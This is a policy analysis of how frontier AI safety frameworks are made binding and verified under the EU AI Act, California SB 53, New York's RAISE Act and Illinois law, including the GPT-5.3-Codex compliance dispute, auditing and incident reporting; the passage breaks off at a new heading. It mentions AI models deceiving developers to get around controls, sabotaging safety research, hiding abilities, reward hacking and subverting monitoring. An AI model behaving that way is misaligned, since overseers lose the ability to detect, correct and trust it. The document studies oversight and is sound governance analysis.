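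The EU's AI Act requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the developer has promised to do so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

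The Code comes closest to a standard set by the state. A signatory's framework must address four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Neither California's law nor New York's has an equivalent rule.

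| Instrument | Companies covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; framework duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; make no misleading statements about risk or compliance | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with a detailed framework and a disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 |
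| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework and transparency reports; file a disclosure statement; undergo annual audits | Disclosure duties January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU; systemic-risk duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks; Code signatories also follow a framework and proceed only if risk is acceptable | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
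| White House Accord | The six signatories | Four layers of controls and audits, all voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Under the Illinois timetable given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will have had framework duties in California for two years before their Illinois duties begin.

### Who writes the trigger, and how it can change

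In all three states, the company writes the trigger. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law requires approval for a change or forbids weakening a trigger. A company could lawfully remove a promise to pause from its statutory framework, as Anthropic removed one from its own policy, if it published the new text and a justification.

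The 30 days run from the change itself, so a company may operate for up to a month under a version the public has not seen. It may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A company could plausibly cite public safety to redact the test score that counts as meeting a trigger, in which case outsiders would know that a threshold existed but not where it was.

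Whether a company has broken the law can depend on when it rewrites its trigger. A company that finds its trigger inconvenient can avoid a breach by rewriting it before releasing the model, even if only a day before. If it rewrites the trigger after the release, it has still breached the framework that applied on the day of release.

Signatories of the EU Code also write their own tiers, but with less freedom. They must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the framework and each update within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. A company that weakens its framework must still meet the Act's requirements, so the Commission can still find that it has done too little.

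The Accord contains no trigger, but its signatories could agree on one at their meetings. If a large developer then added the trigger to its California framework, SB 53 would make it binding.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Because the model had a High cybersecurity rating, the company added safeguards against customer misuse, including automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. The dispute was about a separate danger, that of what the model might do on its own, including when OpenAI's staff used it.

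The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. According to the Midas Project, a High cybersecurity rating required further safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

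OpenAI had addressed the point in the model's system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in future versions of the framework.

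The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards if the model was High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in cybersecurity, so on its reading, whether the safeguards were due depended on the model's autonomy.

OpenAI conceded in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked this autonomy, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing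 tasks autonomously.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (small units of text). OpenAI wrote that its network-attack tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of long, multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it rarely acted covertly, though it scored 0.88 out of 1 on tasks that instructed it to sabotage another model, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

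OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It activated safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, but withheld them for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the first standard to both, the safeguards might have been required even on its own reading.

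OpenAI's defence therefore relied heavily on that reading. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI said this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment, but thought it showed that the models had a low tendency to misbehave.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the documents were ambiguous and wrote that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding on the allegation appears to have been made public since.

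California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which involved experimental models newer than GPT-5.3-Codex. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and seeks to end a public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A court may therefore have to consider what a company's safety policies oblige it to do, even if nobody ever rules on GPT-5.3-Codex.

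### When the company's own text is the legal standard

Under SB 53, a company writes the rule it must follow, is the first to interpret it and can rewrite it, whereas usually a legislature writes the rule and a court settles what it means. If the wording is unclear, the company will prefer the reading under which it has already complied.

The note in the system card shows how hard it can be to tell interpretation from amendment. If OpenAI was only explaining what the framework had always meant, it had changed nothing and owed no justification. If the note narrowed the duty, it was arguably a material modification. OpenAI could then say that it published the change and its reason on the day of release, but that would not excuse earlier internal use, which is what the disputed safeguards concerned.

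A court would have some grounds for choosing the stricter reading. In contract law, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and the California Legislature directed that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". But courts are wary of penalising conduct that a rule did not clearly forbid. This objection is weaker when the company chose the words itself, though the Attorney General would still have to prove what those words required. An official with limited staff may prefer cases where the duty is clear.

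Ambiguity also affects companies that want to comply. Engineers need to know before a model's release whether they must build a safeguard, and OpenAI says it noticed the problem only "recently". A framework that defined long-range autonomy and named a test for it would have settled whether the safeguard was required months earlier, whichever reading OpenAI had chosen.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

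A law that holds developers to their own safety promises can penalise those that make testable ones. Suppose two developers have identical models that complete 55 percent of a set of eight-hour tasks. One developer has promised to suspend internal use of any model that completes half of the tasks. The other has promised "appropriate safeguards" if a model's autonomy becomes "significant". The first must suspend use or break the law, while the second can keep using its model and argue about what "significant" means. The first developer's lawyers will probably advise against making another testable promise.

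Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. He meant that compliance should be easy. This also supports the criticism of the law, because a plan that promises little is the easiest to comply with.

A framework can be only so vague. It has to cover all ten topics, and a company that describes loose practices as rigorous risks making a misleading statement. New York's requirement for detail and the EU's for measurable tiers are stronger limits. The Illinois audits may help less than they seem to, because an auditor who tests a company against its own standards cannot make a vague standard precise, though the auditor could report that there was too little to test.

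The best reply is that these laws exist partly to produce evidence for stricter ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies can then check the claims and write better rules. The report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and it treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic or the California agency that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not disinterested.

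The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports the reply. Outsiders could compare the framework with the system card because OpenAI had published both, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish that kind of material. But OpenAI had published such documents before the law, so SB 53 was not solely responsible for making the comparison possible. The law's main effect was to make an alleged broken promise a possible legal violation.

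The Hugging Face attack gives it less support. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The most important evidence from the law's first year therefore did not come from the law's requirements. But the incident did shift the politics, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law.

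SB 53's built-in review is also narrow. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. The department does not have to recommend what a trigger should contain, so the legislature would have to set any minimum standard on its own initiative. New York's office has a broader role because its annual reports must include any changes it recommends to the Act, but the first report is not due until 2028. The criticism that companies' promises can be vague will still apply until one of these states uses the evidence to tighten its requirements.

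### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress has neither passed a law on these commitments nor overridden the states' laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that federal legislation had stalled and that states were still regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to. By July, states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Most do not concern frontier models, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts bills among those that would also require published safety frameworks.

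Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it in several ways. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes a proposed ban on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected, and a later attempt to add an override to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties opposed the second attempt. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it cannot repeal them.

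The argument for having federal law override state AI rules is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, October 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assessed Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI. Londono argued that a federal law would help only if it were a single statute that replaced state rules, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

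State rules for frontier models vary less than the number of bills suggests. New York copied much of California's text, and Illinois drew on both. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result a de facto national framework. The three states still differ on audits, filings and deadlines, and other states could diverge further. A federal statute could remove those differences and go further than the states by setting minimum triggers, but it could equally replace the states' duties with weaker ones.

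California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If Congress overrode the state laws without itself requiring developers to follow their frameworks, those frameworks would again be voluntary promises in the United States, as the Accord is now. The EU's duties would still apply to any model a developer offered in the EU.

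## Who verifies that a trigger has been met

A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks only works if someone finds out when they don't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, most of the evidence on both sides came from a document that OpenAI wrote about its own model. Verification means checking by someone other than the decision-maker. A verifier might check whether the test was sound, whether the developer correctly judged if the trigger had been met, or whether it carried out the required response.

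These checks need different evidence. To check a test, an evaluator needs the model, preferably with its safeguards off, and enough time and computing power to repeat the hard parts. Someone could often check a judgement using only the framework and the unredacted results. To check a response, someone has to see inside the company whether the monitoring runs, who can copy the weights, and whether staff stopped using the model when they were supposed to.

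The Midas Project could use published documents to dispute OpenAI's judgement, but it could not rerun the tests or inspect the internal monitoring. AISI could check OpenAI's rating of the Astra models with its own test, but it ran the models without the cyber safeguards, so it could not check whether those safeguards worked.

| Verifier | What it can see | Who pays it | What it knows best | Does its finding bind the developer? |
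|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and board | Everything, in principle | The developer | The model and how the company tested it | Yes, if the executives or board accept it |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever their agreement allows, which can include training and internal use | Varies; some take no fee | Testing methods and, with time, the company's habits | No, but they may publish |
| Outside evaluators | Usually a nearly finished model and selected documents | The developer, donors or both | Particular dangers, such as hacking or deception | No |
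| Registered auditors | Records and controls relevant to a law | The developer | Audit procedure; technical skill varies | No, but a bad report may prompt an investigation |
| Government institutes | Models that developers submit, or that the law lets officials demand | Taxpayers | National security threats | Rarely; the EU is the main exception |
| Sector regulators | The deployer's records and systems | Taxpayers or fees from the sector | What a failure would do to patients or customers | It binds the deployer, seldom the developer |
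| Whistleblowers | What their own job shows them | The developer, as their employer | What the company actually did | No, but they can start an investigation |

### The developer's own staff and board

Insiders can see the most, but their employer loses money if they find that a model has met a trigger. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic arose even though the company had a designated officer for these decisions, and most developers have not promised to appoint one.

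SaferAI, a nonprofit, measured such promises in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its December 2025 rating of 12 companies. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted parts: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. A company that wrote "we may consider" a step scored lower than one that wrote "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

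| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

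Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Companies could gain most from copying one another on governance. A framework that combined the best existing promise on each governance criterion would score 75 percent, compared with the median of 20 percent.

SaferAI rated companies' documents without checking their conduct. A company could score well by promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lacked skill or independence. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI concedes that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that writes little down from a careless one with a good framework. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

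The ratings also depend on who does the rating. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, partly because it counted evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It was right to disclose this, but an accountant with a similar conflict of interest would normally have to decline the job.

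### Outside and embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally, often long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but its example is strong.

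In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, partly to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That verification would cover all three checks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, reports that the company has begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Its stated criteria include expertise and independence, and an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates.

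Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise, but the company's first agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a test's scoring). Neither project is designed to decide whether a model has reached OpenAI's High or Critical threshold.

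NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise. He still praised the choice of groups and welcomed the work, since nobody had forced OpenAI to allow it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which could leave it without a definitive finding. The public knows this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, without which readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

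*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop conditional commitments, now works at Anthropic, which shows how closely connected people in this field are. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. The usual worry about fees therefore applies less to METR than to a commercial auditor.

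Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Publication still gives METR some leverage. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, the decision would attract press coverage, and the company would lose some of the trust it had hoped to gain. METR has less leverage if Anthropic instead narrows the next agreement.

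Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to prove or disprove in public reports. This method would suit conditional commitments, because a developer could claim, for example, that a model has not reached the threshold or that its monitoring covers all internal use. An evaluator could disprove the second claim by finding one team whose work nobody monitors.

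### Auditors under California and Illinois law

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. An early version would have given developers legal protection if a state-approved body certified their models. By July 2026, the bill proposed a seven-member commission that would write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one for safety (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The final text has no commission and does not require the state to write either standard (CalMatters, *SB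 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating the organisations that assess AI companies and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. These organisations may charge market rates, but their fee cannot depend on the result.

The state will therefore decide who is qualified to judge a model, but it won't define what makes a model safe. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. Its weakness is that a developer expecting a bad finding can choose not to request an assessment.

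AB 1405 has firmer rules but starts later. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it need not test what a model can do. The auditor must report whether the company followed its safety protocols within the audit's scope. It must also list any important gaps in the access it received, which would put a complaint like Apollo's on record. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

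Registered auditors may not check their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) summarises an earlier version, which would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops an individual from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

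The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. AB 1405 deals with professional conduct, but the other two objections still apply. They matter most in Illinois, the only state that requires the largest developers to undergo audits.

Illinois's AI safety act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor examines the company's internal controls and its compliance with the Act, then reports whether it has "substantially complied" and explains each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's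 emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

WSGR Data Advisor notes that the auditor must receive unredacted versions of the developer's published material. The auditor could then properly check how the company judged a trigger, including any score it had hidden from the public. Under a May version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. That version also barred either party from holding a financial interest in the other and barred fees that depended on the result.

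The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An annual audit could also establish that a company broke its framework, but it may come too late to hold back the release. An auditor who visited every January would have examined the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex eleven months afterwards, when OpenAI had already moved on to more capable models.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI has an advantage over commercial auditors because developers do not pay for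 its judgement, but it can face political pressure instead. Axios notes that its previous director was reportedly pushed out after four days.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing frontier models. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window, according to PPC Land, and the signed order cut it to 30 days after industry objections. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

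On August 4, officials went through the draft framework in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But those reasons don't apply to which models qualify for review, who makes the decision, or what follows a bad result. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the government has followed its own procedure.

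A voluntary review may still be enforceable in practice if the government can use another of its powers. Forlini reports that in June officials effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing their release.

In the EU, the AI Office can investigate a model without the developer's agreement. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to use these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Signatories to the Code of Practice are also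 expected to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception suggests that the drafters expected a shortage of qualified evaluators.

### Sector regulators and whistleblowers

A sector regulator usually has access to a model only through the firm that uses it. A banking regulator can ask a bank which systems the model is allowed to change and read the logs of what it did, but it can't repeat a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. Sector regulators are better placed to check some of the responses to a trigger. If a developer withdraws a model version, for instance, a health regulator could find out whether a hospital is still running it.

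Whistleblowers may be the only source of evidence that a company has altered or ignored a result. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that Illinois gives them more protection than California does, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

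Whistleblower protection depends on who counts as a covered employee. The May version of the Illinois bill defined the term as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition might exclude an engineer in another department who noticed a false test result, or an embedded evaluator from METR, who works on site but for a different employer. Evaluators' contracts need to protect their right to speak because the whistleblower laws may not.

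### When the audited company chooses its auditor

The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

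The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system. The others had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of this second group and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference remained when the economists compared the same audit firms under both systems, so a shortage of honest or competent auditors cannot explain it. Plants under the new system also cut their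 pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they might reinforce one another. Suppose that an auditor gains G by pleasing its client, mostly in future business. If someone repeats a share q of its tests, a repeat exposes a false report with probability d, and exposure costs the auditor L, then honesty pays when:

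q × d × L > G

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor gains $5 million from a false report (G) and loses $20 million if it is exposed (L), and that repeating the test has a 50 percent chance of exposing it (d). Someone would have to repeat half of all tests to make false reporting unprofitable. If the chance of exposure were 90 percent, repeating 28 percent would be enough. If the client could not choose its auditor, G would fall towards zero and occasional repeats might be enough.

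Aircraft certification shows what can happen when the people checking a product work for its maker. The comparison is relevant because, in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Amodei proposed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model for regulating AI. He wanted qualified third parties to test frontier models, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high standards.

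The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported feeling undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve these employees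 individually and prohibited interference with their work.

Delegation does not always end this way. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying became much safer in that time. But on the MAX, the FAA, which could stop the aircraft, did not have the information that Boeing's employees had.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result is a serious warning for Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their auditors much as the plants did. Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve the problem, because an auditor may still favor the developer in the hope of being hired again next year. Illinois already has part of a remedy. Levi and colleagues note that the state can charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering the Act. If legislators extended those charges to cover audits, the state could assign and pay the auditors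 itself.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in Illinois, which will have perhaps half a dozen large developers and a handful of groups able to assess them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Two of those groups already work with several of the developers. People with the right skills have often worked for a developer, so a strict rule against recent employees would exclude some of the best candidates. *Trust but Verify*, the jointly written Carnegie report on SB 53, argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. Public money for training auditors may do more for independence than another conflict-of-interest rule, because auditors who are in demand depend less on any one client.

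Pollution auditors also had an agreed limit and an instrument to measure against it, whereas an AI trigger may rest on a word such as "meaningful". That would make d low in the calculation above, because a developer could attribute a different result to reasonable differences in method. Clearer triggers would make repeat tests more useful.

Repeat tests are the easiest part to carry over. A government institute could rerun a few randomly chosen tests from each developer. The main cost would be building the tests, since runs on AISI's Zero Energy network were cheap once the network was built. Developers would have to provide the model version they tested and the tools they used, and keep both long enough for the tests to be repeated.

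The MAX case suggests retesting a model after it changes. Boeing strengthened MCAS after its early safety analysis, and a developer can likewise give a model better tools, more computing power or further training after an evaluator has finished. The evaluator's finding then applies only to the earlier version. A framework should state which changes require a new test, and the developer needs to report those changes to someone outside the company.

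### One technical verifier or one for each sector

Bank, health and energy regulators could each build a team to test frontier models, or they could all rely on one technical body. The shortage of specialists is a reason to use one body. If five regulators each wanted ten specialists, they would compete with one another and with developers, which pay far more, for fifty people. Each regulator would also need access to unreleased models, and storing a model's weights in more places gives thieves more chances to steal them. A developer might also face five versions of the same hacking test and get five ratings, whereas a central verifier could run the test once and share the result.

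A sector regulator would answer that the central body may test the wrong thing. Ratings for catastrophic risk do not cover everyday errors, and a hospital's version of a model comes with its own instructions, records and staff. Errors also do more harm in some sectors than in others. A false alarm that delays a marketing tool does little harm, but one that removes a model from an emergency department might lead to deaths, so regulators in the two sectors could reasonably act on different levels of evidence.

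If every sector relied on the same verifier, they would also share its blind spots. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra were less alarming than AISI's, and the difference drew attention to the lack of active defenders on AISI's network. Regulators might have missed this limitation if they had all relied on AISI alone.

On balance, the shortage of skilled people is a good reason to centralise tests of the underlying model, as long as other evaluators can challenge the results, but not to centralise decisions about how the model is used. Sector regulators should test the products their firms run and decide how much evidence they need before acting. They would need a few staff who can read a technical report critically, and a right to put questions to the central body before it designs its tests. CAISI comes closest to filling the central role in the United States, but its access to models depends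 on agreements with developers, and the published descriptions of those agreements mention no right for a bank or hospital regulator to see its findings.

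## Who must be told, and how fast

Developers may have to report that a model has met a trigger, which is a warning of possible harm. They may also have to report actual harm, or a near miss, in which a control failed but nobody was hurt. California, New York and Illinois set short deadlines mainly for actual harm, and none sets a deadline for reporting a trigger as such.

### Triggers, harm and near misses

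SB 53 requires a large developer to publish risk summaries for a model only when it releases the model. Before then, the state learns about the model mainly through a confidential summary of the risks of using it inside the company. The developer must send this summary to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows a different schedule only if the state office agrees. SB 53 set no deadline for OpenAI to tell California that it had rated Astra Critical, but OpenAI published the rating anyway.

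The summaries also depend on the company doing risk assessments. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a company that must report only its risk assessments has a reason to do fewer of them, or less rigorous ones, unless the law sets a minimum. In California, the developer sets that minimum in its own framework.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the computing threshold for systemic risk. Signatories of the Code of Practice also report each such model's risks to the AI Office around the time of its release. No comparable deadline applies when a developer discovers a dangerous capability halfway through training.

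California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, using four categories. Three require harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

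### What starts each clock

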